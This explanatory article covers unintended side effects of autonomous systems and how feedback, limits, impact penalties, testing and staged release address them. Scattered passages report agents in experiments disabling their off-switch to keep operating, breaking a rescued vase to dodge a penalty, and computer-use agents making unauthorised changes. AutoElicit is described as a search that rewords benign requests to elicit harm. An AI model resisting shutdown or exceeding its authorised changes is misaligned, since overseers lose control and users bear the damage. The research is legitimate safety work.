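# Correcting unpredicted side effects of autonomous systems through feedback and oversight

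## What an unpredicted side effect is and how correction works

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out its own sequence of actions towards a goal, without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, robot vacuum cleaners and software agents. The system chooses its actions using a model, which is a simplified description of its surroundings and how its actions affect them, and an objective, which gives each outcome a score. The designer builds the system and sets its model, objective and limits before it runs, while the operator runs it and can watch, stop or change it.

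A side effect is an unwanted, unintended effect of a system's actions that its model or objective did not represent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, uses a similar definition and focuses on effects discovered only after deployment. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* uses the term more broadly, to include welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. It defines side effects by changes in the real world because an inaccurate model can fail to predict what a plan will do, and a designer who checks the plan against that same model will then find nothing wrong.

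### A car and a vacuum cleaner

The survey opens with an autonomous car whose designer has carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. The car drives through a puddle without slowing and splashes people on the pavement. Its model rewards short travel time but doesn't account for splashing pedestrians, so driving through the puddle at full speed is the best choice according to the model.

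*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) simulates a version of this problem in which the car crosses a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Each move has a travel cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Crossing a puddle at high speed also carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby, but the car's original model does not include that penalty. On a ten-move route with three puddles, one of them near a pedestrian, driving at high speed throughout gives a travel cost of 10 and splashing penalties of 20. Slowing down for the puddles raises the travel cost to 13 and removes the penalties. A car planning with the original model compares only the travel costs, so it chooses high speed throughout. Slowing down on this route requires a slack of 3, where slack is the amount of task performance the system may give up to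 avoid side effects.

A penalty per splash doesn't account for users who may tolerate an occasional splash but object to constant splashing, as Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues point out in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. In one version of their example, driving fast through puddles with nobody near counts as a mild side effect only if it makes up more than a quarter of the journey. A car that tracks its position and speed but doesn't count the puddles it crosses cannot detect when it has passed that threshold. Real cars also misjudge water, and can be too cautious or not cautious enough. During a storm in Austin, according to Futurism's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle*, one driverless taxi would not cross a small puddle, while at least two others drove into a flooded stretch and stopped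 there.

The vacuum cleaner example from the start is a real case. In early 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was napping on the floor when her robot vacuum sucked in her hair. According to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015), she looked for the power switch while the machine kept running, and four firefighters eventually freed her. Saisubramanian and colleagues call the machine a Roomba, which seems to be a mistake. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) also used that name at first, then added a statement from iRobot, the Roomba's maker, that the vacuum was not one of its models.

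### Why models stay incomplete

Saisubramanian and colleagues claim that no designer can anticipate every side effect and deal with it before deployment. They agree that designers can do this for some side effects, and it is fair to say of any single case, such as pedestrians or people asleep on the floor, that the designer should have thought of it. They present their claim as a fact about practice and do not prove it, but the reasons for it are good.

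Side effects go unpredicted partly because nobody can write down every consequence of an action, which artificial intelligence researchers call the ramification problem. Driving through a puddle moves a car forward, but it also throws up spray, soaks a coat and perhaps makes a cyclist swerve. People also cannot write down every condition that must hold for an action to have its expected result, which is called the qualification problem. Braking stops a car unless there is ice, oil or wet leaves on the road. Designers leave most of these details out on purpose, since a model that included them all may be too large to plan with. Srivastava and colleagues give this as a reason for not just adding more features to the car's description of its state. Better simulators are only a partial solution, because designers build those too and leave out details in the same way.

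The setting also changes, because a company tests a system in one place and sells it in many. The difference between test conditions and working conditions, called distributional shift in the technical literature, is hard to assess in advance. For example, the vacuum's design can be harmless in homes where people sleep in beds but hazardous where they rest on the floor. CBS News notes that many middle-aged and older Koreans prefer to rest on the floor, and that Western mattresses became widely available in Korea only in the 1990s.

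Preferences also differ between people and cultures, so the same effect can bother one user but not another. However detailed the physical model is, the designer would still have to know the particular user to predict whether an effect will bother them.

### What does not count

Saisubramanian and colleagues define a side effect as one that arises while the system works as its designer built it and nobody interferes. This excludes breakdowns, such as a car's brakes failing, and attacks, such as somebody tampering with a car's sensors to make it swerve. The distinction is not always clear, because their own example of a safety-critical side effect is a car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals, which many engineers would call a failure of perception.

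Side effects are harder to separate from wrong objectives. Research on value alignment studies systems whose objective departs from what people value. Such systems do produce more side effects, but a system with a legitimate objective can cause them too. The survey's example is a group of self-driving cars in Boston that were instructed not to run into obstacles. The cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The rule against hitting obstacles was worth keeping, but the cars lacked the information that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Their developers later added it.

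Describing every side effect as a defect in the objective fits the puddle car better than the seagulls. A complete objective would have accounted for the splashing, since the car's objective rightly included travel time but omitted keeping pedestrians dry. In the seagull case, the cars lacked knowledge of how birds behave, which a longer list of values would not have supplied. In practice, adding a missing value requires someone to judge what matters, whereas supplying a missing fact requires better knowledge of the world.

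### Seven properties

Side effects differ in ways that determine which corrections are possible. The survey sorts them by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability and exclusivity.

Whether a system can stay in service during correction depends on how severe the side effect is. A safety-critical effect requires suspending the system, redesigning its model and testing it extensively before it returns to service. Users can largely ignore a mild one. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects, like the car's splashing, fall between the two: they need attention but don't justify withdrawing the product. In these cases the system can adjust its behaviour while it continues to work. The conjecture fits their examples, but they have no counts to support it.

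A reversible side effect can be corrected after it happens. If a robot leaves marks on a wall, a coat of paint will cover them, although a person may have to do the painting. Feedback after a robot breaks a vase can only protect other vases, so prevention is much more valuable when an effect is irreversible.

The 2022 paper defines avoidability exactly. Let N(ζ, E) be the probability that a side effect occurs when the system follows the path ζ in the environment E. The effect is avoidable in E if the system can complete the task in some way that gives N(ζ, E) = 0 on every path it might take. Otherwise it is unavoidable, and someone has to decide how much harm the task is worth, which depends on the user's tolerance. According to the survey, splashing is unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles, but this is true only if the car can't cross them slowly enough to avoid splashing.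 Avoidability therefore depends on both the system's abilities and its surroundings. Saisubramanian and colleagues show that a person can remove even previously unavoidable effects by rearranging the environment. In the car's case, that might mean draining the road.

How often a side effect occurs affects how soon anyone notices it and how widely a fix should apply. An effect can be rare across all uses but common for a few users. Hair getting caught in the vacuum, for example, is presumably common among people who sleep on the floor. An average over all customers would hide this, and a setting for those households may work better than a change for everyone.

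A side effect is stochastic if it does not always follow when its conditions hold. One clear observation of a non-stochastic effect is enough to justify a rule against the action, but evidence of a stochastic effect comes slowly. In the survey's example, a robot sometimes slips while pushing a box, and 20 per cent of its slips scratch the wall. After ten slips there is about one chance in nine that no scratch has appeared, and an observer could easily conclude that slipping is harmless. Eight of the ten correction methods that the survey compares assume that side effects are not stochastic.

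Observability concerns what the system itself can sense. A system can sense an effect without recognising it as bad. For example, a robot may detect the scratch on the wall but have no information that anyone minds. If a person supplies the judgement, the system only needs to sense the conditions that lead to the harm. The car doesn't have to detect a wet coat if it can detect puddles and pedestrians and somebody tells it that the combination is a problem. A system that has to identify side effects without help needs far more general knowledge. If a system can sense neither the harm nor the conditions that lead to it, it cannot use the person's judgement, and changing the surroundings may be better.

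Exclusivity is whether the effect stops the system from finishing its task. Effects that do are easy to spot. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that driverless taxis had become stuck on flooded streets. The traffic jams made the problem obvious. The splashing car still arrives on time, so its performance record looks excellent. Most research concerns effects that let the system finish its task, because testing for task success will not reveal them.

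### The control loop

*Overview of the Field*, a chapter of a report on control engineering, describes engineers' standard scheme for correction as a cycle in which a controller senses how a system is running, compares this with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and acts on the system. A sensor takes the measurement, and the target is the value the measurement should have. The controller, which can be a machine or a human, compares the two and chooses the correction, and the actuator carries it out. A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the system away from its target. Delay is the time that information or action takes to get round the loop.

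Let r be the target and y(t) the measurement at time t. The error is e(t) = r − y(t). In the simplest scheme, the correction is proportional to the error, u(t) = K·e(t), where K sets how strongly the controller responds. If measurements arrive with a delay d, the controller has to use an outdated error, r − y(t − d).

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. If the heater warms the room by a tenth of a degree a minute and the sensor lags by five minutes, the room is already half a degree too warm when the reading reaches the setting. A good thermostat allows for this lag by switching the heating off before the reading reaches the setting.

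Feedback acts on a measured error, whereas feedforward uses a model to predict which action will produce the desired result. A car that slows because its map shows a puddle ahead is using feedforward, and if the map is right, the car avoids splashing anyone. Feedback works without a theory of what went wrong, which is its great advantage where models are incomplete, but it can't act until an error appears. Engineers often combine the two.

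Feedback and prediction both fail at first against an unpredicted side effect. The puddle car's feedback loops for speed and lane position may all work perfectly, but none of them has a sensor or a target for whether pedestrians get splashed, so splashing them produces no error. The car's predictions also miss the problem because its model omits the splash. The correction has to come from a wider loop that includes people. A pedestrian complains (the sensor), the operator decides that the car should slow down (the controller), and a software change makes it do so (the actuator). This loop is much slower than the ones inside the car. Its detection delay, the time between the effect and the moment when someone able to correct it learns of it, might be weeks, during which the car keeps splashing people.

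Detecting a problem quickly does not guarantee quick correction either. The woman in Changwon learned of the problem at once, but she could not switch the machine off and had to wait for the firefighters.

### Two meanings of "explicit" and "implicit"

Writers on this subject use the words "explicit" and "implicit" both for control and for feedback, and they mean different things by them.

tsvibt (2022) contrasts explicit control, which works from stated goals, with control through learning whose results do not yet exist, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Anyone who relies on such learning gives up some control to whatever it produces. Explicit control of an autonomous system consists of rules, limits and penalties that the designer writes down before the system runs. Whether control is explicit is separate from whether it is adaptive, meaning that the controller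 changes its own settings in response to what it measures. A thermostat that adjusts its own switching point is adaptive, but its control is still explicit because its target is set on a dial.

Setting that dial is also a simple case of delegation, in which one party sets a standard and another applies it. tsvibt argues that such delegates often need continual new information and settings, because the one who delegates is usually more capable in most other respects. Unlike the puddle car, its operator knows about coats and tempers, so a single instruction at the start is unlikely to be enough.

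Explicit and implicit feedback differ in how a judgement reaches the system. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as approving or correcting an action. Implicit feedback is information inferred from what people do or have done. In a method by Shah and colleagues, which Saisubramanian and colleagues review, a robot infers preferences from the state of a room before it acts, assuming that the people there have already arranged things to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that they have been taking care to walk round it. The method requires information about how the room would change if left alone, because otherwise the robot cannot tell whether the vase is intact through care or by accident.

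The two distinctions are independent. An operator could combine explicit feedback with implicit control by approving or rejecting the puddle car's manoeuvres one by one and training it on those judgements until it slows for puddles without a written rule. A designer could instead study how human drivers slow down beside a crowded pavement, infer that they are trying not to splash anyone, and write a speed limit for puddles into the software, which is implicit feedback with explicit control.

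## Limits and penalties set before the system runs

To prevent side effects before a system starts work, designers can set limits, which forbid some actions or conditions, or add penalties, which lower an action's score but leave it available. A limit usually protects against a harm somebody has described, so researchers have tried to design penalties that also discourage harms nobody thought of.

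### How hazard analysis produces limits

To find the limits a system needs, engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the system could cause harm. One technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits side effects well because it covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe its four steps in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

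The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, the system states that can lead to those losses. For the puddle car, the loss might be a soaked pedestrian and the hazard a car moving fast through standing water beside a pavement. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows which part sends commands, what the commands act on and what measurements come back.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. A command to slow down might not come when the car needs it, so the car fails to slow for a puddle. It might come when the car doesn't need it, so the car brakes hard on a dry motorway with a lorry close behind. It might also come at the wrong time, such as when the front wheels are already in the water, or last for the wrong length of time, so the car speeds up while its back wheels are still in the water. In the last step, the analyst works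 out why each of these could happen. For example, a camera might mistake a puddle for dark asphalt.

The analyst can derive a limit from each unsafe command, such as a maximum speed for entering standing water near a pedestrian. But this is possible only if someone identified splashing a pedestrian as a loss in the first step. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts using STPA have found hazards that less structured methods missed, but they know of no hazard analysis that can guarantee finding them all.

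### Three devices that enforce limits

The simplest limit is on where and when the system may run. Car makers call the permitted roads, speeds and weather the operational design domain. The designer lists the conditions, tests the system in them and adds a check that stops the system or hands control to a person when a condition no longer holds. This keeps the system out of untested conditions, provided that its sensors can detect the change. The system also needs a safe way to stop, because a car that detects heavy rain halfway across a bridge can't simply switch off.

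A shield is a program that checks each action the system proposes and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. Suppose a car moves up to 3 cells per step along a road, can change its speed by at most 1 each step, and must not enter a puddle at more than 1. The designer first marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which no available action is sure to avoid a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more to mark. A car travelling at 3 with a puddle two cells ahead hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can only slow to 2 and will enter the puddle too fast, so the designer marks that state. If the car is travelling at 2 with the puddle five cells ahead, accelerating to 3 would put it in that state, so the shield replaces that action with staying at 2.

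A car that starts in an unmarked state will never break the rule, whatever its main program has learned. This guarantee assumes that the sensors report the state correctly and that the shield's model includes everything the car and its surroundings might do. If wet leaves keep the car from losing a full unit of speed per step, the guarantee no longer holds.

A takeover controller is useful when the main controller is too complex to verify, as learned controllers often are. In the Simplex architecture, engineers pair the main controller with a simple takeover controller that performs worse but whose behaviour they can verify. They calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the system could leave this region before the next check and, if so, gives control to the simple controller.

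On a drone, the simple controller might only level the aircraft and keep it hovering. The complex controller could then issue any command without causing a crash. This guarantee holds only if the monitor, sensors and simple controller work and the engineers have allowed for the strongest wind the drone will meet.

### The Warsaw accident

A carefully designed safety rule did not fit the conditions in which an airliner landed at Warsaw in 1993. To help them stop on the runway, airliners use ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Either can cause a crash if it opens in flight. In 1991, a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died.

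Airbus designed the A320 to keep its spoilers and thrust reversers locked until sensor readings indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers required either a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required that load on both main landing gears.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board approached Warsaw in rain. The crew expected a sudden change in the wind, so they flew faster than usual and kept the right wing low. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the load condition was not met, and the wheels on the ground slid on a film of water instead of spinning up, so the spoilers and reversers stayed shut. The pilots could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and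 hit an embankment, killing two people.

The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, and a slower approach would probably have avoided the accident. But the lock also deprived the aircraft of more than 700 metres of braking distance while working as designed. Its designers had used load and wheel speed to infer that the aircraft was on the ground, and both indicators were wrong during this landing. Airbus later lowered the load threshold, which it could do only after somebody knew about the problem.

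### Penalties for harms nobody listed

In the late 2010s, several researchers looked for a penalty function that would discourage large, unnecessary changes in general, so that nobody would have to list every harm. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that a robot that breaks equipment hinders nearly every goal involving that equipment. A robot that keeps many goals achievable will therefore probably keep the right one achievable too, even if nobody has written it down.

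Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into two parts. The baseline s′ is the state used for comparison, and the deviation d measures how much worse the actual state s is. The system then maximises its task reward minus β·d(s; s′), where β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

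d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the system can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the system can reach x from s and 0 if it can't. The formula gives the average loss of access to states, without counting gains.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room made of two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands on the square between them. Going through the vase takes two moves and going around it takes four. The robot can be in five places while the vase is intact and in six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. It can reach all 11 while the vase is intact but only six after breaking it, so the penalty, which is the fraction of states it can no longer reach, is 5/11, or about 0.45.

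If each move subtracts 1 from the robot's reward and the penalty applies once, breaking the vase subtracts 2 + 0.45β in total, whereas the detour subtracts 4. The robot therefore takes the detour if β is greater than about 4.4. It doesn't need to be told that vases matter, but someone still has to choose β.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces access to states with the ability to achieve goals. The designer supplies extra reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward that the system could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a now and then did its best, with later rewards counting for less. If ∅ means doing nothing, the formulas are

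PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the ordinary task reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty's size from depending on the units of the extra rewards.

In the same room, suppose one extra reward function gives 1 per step while the vase is intact and another gives 1 per step while the robot is in the bottom right corner. Each later step counts for 0.9 of the one before. If the robot does nothing on its first step, the two functions are worth 10 and 6.56. If it breaks the vase, they are worth 1 and 7.29. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 9 + 0.73 = 9.73, or 0.59 after scaling. The first step of the detour changes only the second function's value and has a scaled penalty of 0.04. Over the whole journey, the scaled penalties are 0.70 through the vase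 and 0.19 around it, so the robot takes the detour if λ is greater than about 3.9.

### How the baseline changes behaviour

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline also penalises the system for changes it didn't cause. In a gridworld (a small simulated world) that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The person eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so a system with this penalty takes the dish off the belt.

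Another option is to compare the present with what would have happened if the system had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but can create a different one. In a second gridworld, the system earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the comparison world, the system is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. Suppose the penalty is one point per step and 18 steps remain. After collecting its 50 points, the system can avoid most of the 18-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

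A stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing the system's latest action only with what would have happened if the system had skipped it. The system is then penalized for each change once, when it makes it. This can miss delayed effects, as in Turner and colleagues' example of a system that disables its off-switch two steps before shutdown. Suppose it has one extra reward function, which gives 1 for every step the system stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250, but skipping the action for one step is worth 249, because the system can still disable the switch afterward. The penalty is 1 when it should be 250. Simulating what follows if the system does nothing further fixes this, but requires a good model of the environment.

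Penalties that compare a system's actions with doing nothing also require doing nothing to be safe. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that a car penalized this way might stop steering because that seems the least disruptive choice. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default for the car, such as following the road, but admit that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

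### The early experiments

In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, badly designed penalties did worse than no penalty. They trained a simple learning program on gridworlds with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the harmful behaviour as 0, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In the sushi world, the program scored 0.8 with no penalty but 0 with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline. In the vase world, it scored 0.98 with no penalty but 0 with the baseline of never having acted and the discounted version of relative reachability, in which states that take longer to reach count for less.

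The penalties did help in a third test world, where the shortest route pushes a box into a corner and it cannot be retrieved. The program scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with either relative reachability or attainable utility. It also scored 0 with a cruder measure, based only on whether the system could get back to the baseline state. Pushing the box either way made an exact return impossible, so this measure gave both moves the same maximum penalty.

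For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure that included the harm. The program had no access to this measure. A designer facing an unknown side effect has no such score for choosing β.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, using 30 random reward functions, and the full version behaved well in all five. A version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a moving pallet it should have left alone, and one whose baseline was never having acted put a rescued vase back on the belt. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled its off-switch, because staying on increased what it could achieve. This is why their formula penalises gains too. A simpler version that learned without a model prevented the side effect in the box world with only five random reward functions, but the program never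 finished its task when λ was greater than 1.

These worlds had dozens of states and one side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The system earns points for building patterns or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its points, but the test measures how much the system disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new living cells at random.

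Systems trained only to score points damaged many green patterns. Penalizing them for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced the damage on still levels, but safety remained poor, and larger penalties left the systems doing almost nothing. On levels with spawners, the penalty led systems to destroy the spawners to keep the board as it was.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. They used a single extra reward function, which came from a small neural network that compressed images of the board into one number. They compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

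| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Points, compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

It is surprising that one reward function with no information about green cells worked at all. However, the results vary a lot between tasks, and the researchers tested the systems on the same levels used for training. Systems with the starting-state penalty caused less damage than those with attainable utility preservation when removing red cells and on the still levels with more green cells, but they earned fewer points on both, and usually none on the levels with spawners. A high enough λ again stopped the system from moving.

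### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept parts of these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on agents that imagine the consequences of their actions, uses the stepwise baseline. It penalises only negative changes, which is the choice that led to the disabled off-switch in 2019. In a controlled test, *RLVP* (2026) used penalties without any task reward, and task success fell to zero in every run. It recommends keeping the task reward as the main incentive and adding credit for correct actions, because a system learns only what to avoid from a penalty.

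The weight of the penalty was the weak point of the early methods. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the system runs. Several evaluators, which may be smaller AI models, give scores qᵢ to each possible action and to a cautious default a₀. The penalty is Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, and its weight changes after every step:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

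Here ℓₜ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, α is the harm rate that the operator accepts, and η is the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a fully harmful step raises the weight by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one fully harmful step, which keeps the long-run harm rate at or below one in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that after step t the average harm is at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1), where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the system always chooses the default. The last term shrinks with time but can be large at first. For example, with λ̄ = 0.8 and λ₀ = 0, the bound allows average harm over the first 100 steps to exceed α by nine percentage points.

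The method was tested on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In ten runs of 100 steps on one game, a system without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 5 per cent, the violation rate fell to 6.2 per cent and the reward to 39.5. With a target of 15 per cent, the violation rate was 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5.

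This solves much of the problem of choosing a weight, but only for harms that somebody can recognise. In the games, a language model checked for known types of violation from a list. The proof also assumes the default action is harmless, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies systems that maximise a fixed proxy reward, a designer's imperfect description of what people want. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable system of this kind will cause catastrophe unless the description contains an astronomical amount of information. If the description contains only a modest amount, the system can still improve on the present situation, provided its capabilities are limited enough. This supports restricting what a system can do instead of relying only on better rewards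 or penalties, although the result covers only systems that pursue the proxy as far as they can.

### Locking features until a person releases them

Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a stricter alternative to penalties in 2018. Their method describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The designer marks some features as free to change but may not know whether others are. The system first makes a plan that changes none of the uncertain features, then asks a person which ones it may change.

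The system chooses its questions by minimax regret, to limit how much worse its final plan could be than the best permitted one. Suppose a robot's safe route takes ten moves, a route through a closed door eight, and a route across a carpet six. It doesn't know whether it may open the door or dirty the carpet, and it can ask only one question. If it asks about the door and the answer is no, it takes ten moves when the carpet might have allowed six, a regret of four. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it takes ten moves when the door might have allowed eight. That regret is only two, so it asks about the carpet.

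The robot can learn by asking that someone objects to carpet damage, without first damaging a carpet. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the method assumes that side effects are avoidable, that they always follow from the same actions, and that the system can observe them. If every route crosses the carpet, the robot can't move until someone replies. The method also requires a person who can answer correctly, whereas the impact penalties don't require anyone to answer questions while the system runs.

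### Harms missing from the state description

The main objection to all these penalties is that they can only count changes in the state description. If the puddle car's state consists of its position and speed, soaking a pedestrian changes neither. The car can reach the same states afterwards, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. Attainable utility preservation does too if its extra rewards depend only on position and speed. Feature locking doesn't help either, because its list of features doesn't include whether a pedestrian is dry.

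Overman and Bayati's theory quantifies the same problem. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action is worth more than B above the default, then a penalty weight of B/κ is enough to prevent harm. With B = 1 and κ = 0.5, that weight is 2. If the evaluators score a harmful action and the default almost the same, so that κ is only 0.01, the weight is 100. If the scores are identical, the penalty is zero and no weight can prevent the harm.

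Defenders of cautious defaults can reply that these methods don't need a list of harms. Turner and colleagues prevented side effects with random reward functions, and the later SafeLife system had no instruction to protect green cells. This is a good answer to the complaint that a designer can't label every harm in advance, but not to the objection about missing information, because the green cells were in the images the system received. The experiments show that a system can avoid some damage it observes without being told that the damage is bad, but they don't show that it can avoid damage it can't observe.

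The objection is weaker for software agents, since their changes to files and databases leave a record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks, each specifying the changes the user had authorised. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A limit that blocked every unauthorised change would have prevented these without a list of possible harms. Someone would still have to define the authorised changes for each task, and the limit would not prevent authorised changes that had bad consequences elsewhere.

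In the physical world, restricting the operating conditions is the cautious default that depends least on the state description. A car that may not drive in the rain will splash few people, even if its state description leaves out splashing and its designer never thought of it. However, the car will be of little use in a city where it often rains, such as Glasgow.

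## Detecting an effect that nobody predicted

A self-driving car will eventually splash someone in the rain, and nobody can correct the problem until a person who can change the car learns about it. That person might learn about it from tests before release, a limited first release, a program that monitors the car, a check for unfamiliar conditions, the car's own reports or a complaint.

A robot can detect a scratched wall without being able to tell that the scratch is harmful. A pedestrian soaked by a passing car recognises the harm at once but may not know whose car caused it. Computers are good at detecting changes because they can compare thousands of measurements with earlier ones. To recognise harm, they also need a standard for what counts as harm, and no one has written that standard for an effect that wasn't predicted.

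### Searching before release

The obvious test is to run the system many times in realistic conditions and look for harm, but this reveals surprisingly little about rare effects. Suppose a side effect occurs with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the effect occurs in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, the tester needs enough clean runs that a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced them at most 5 per cent of the time:

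(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

To show with 95% confidence that a system causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without harm, or roughly 3/p, where p is the harm rate to be ruled out. If one run causes harm, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. At ten minutes each, 30,000 runs would take one machine 208 days. A product that passed this test could still harm almost 100 people a day if customers ran it a million times a day.

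The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the tester would recognise the harm. Thirty thousand journeys in dry weather provide no information about puddles, and the same number in the rain will reveal no harm on the pavement if nobody looks there.

A directed search uses fewer runs because it targets the conditions in which harm is likely. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AutoElicit, a tool that searches for harm resulting from harmless requests to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In one example, a user wants a restricted account on a machine, and the agent changes the login settings for every account, which makes the whole machine less secure.

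AutoElicit starts with an ordinary task. A language model suggests a harm that could plausibly happen during the task and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the request is still realistic and doesn't ask for the harm. The agent then carries out the request, and an evaluator model examines what it did. If the evaluator finds no harm, the first model tries another wording, for up to ten rounds.

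The researchers produced 361 reworded requests from 66 tasks as starting points for the search. With the agent Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search found harm from up to 72.5 per cent of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8 per cent in tasks that used several applications. These figures exclude tasks in which the agent caused harm in any of five runs of the original request. However, five runs without harm only rule out harm rates above 45 per cent, so some of the original requests may already have been risky.

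The evaluator also made mistakes. Three researchers checked a sample of the harms it had reported and confirmed 79.5 per cent. In a set of severe operating-system cases on a stronger model, the evaluator reported harm in 93.3 per cent of cases, but people confirmed it in only 56.7 per cent. Many of the confirmed requests also led other agents to cause harm. When the researchers gave 117 of these requests to seven other agents, each agent caused harm at least once in three attempts on between 35 and 54 per cent of them.

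These percentages measure how often a deliberate search finds harm, which is very different from how often users will encounter it. The search also depends on a language model first suggesting possible harms, guided by templates of common ones. It can turn some unpredicted effects into predicted ones with little effort, but it will miss any harm that neither the first model nor the evaluator identifies.

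### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small group of users and extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. Meanwhile, it compares this group with everyone else on whatever it records, such as complaints, repairs or sudden braking. If insurance claims rise only for cars with the new software, the operator has reason to investigate even if nobody has a theory about the cause.

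A staged release can supply the many runs that testing lacks. If a fleet makes a million journeys a day, a release to 1 per cent of it produces 30,000 journeys in three days. But the operator learns only of harm that somebody reports. If people report one splash in ten, the operator needs about 300,000 journeys without a report to make the same claim about how rare splashes are, which takes a month.

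The first group of users may also differ from later ones. If a company first releases a robot vacuum only in homes where people sleep in beds, it won't learn that the vacuum can catch the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, however many homes it includes. Slow effects may not appear before the stage ends, and some effects appear only when many copies of the system are in use, such as a traffic jam that forms when every car in a district chooses the same side street.

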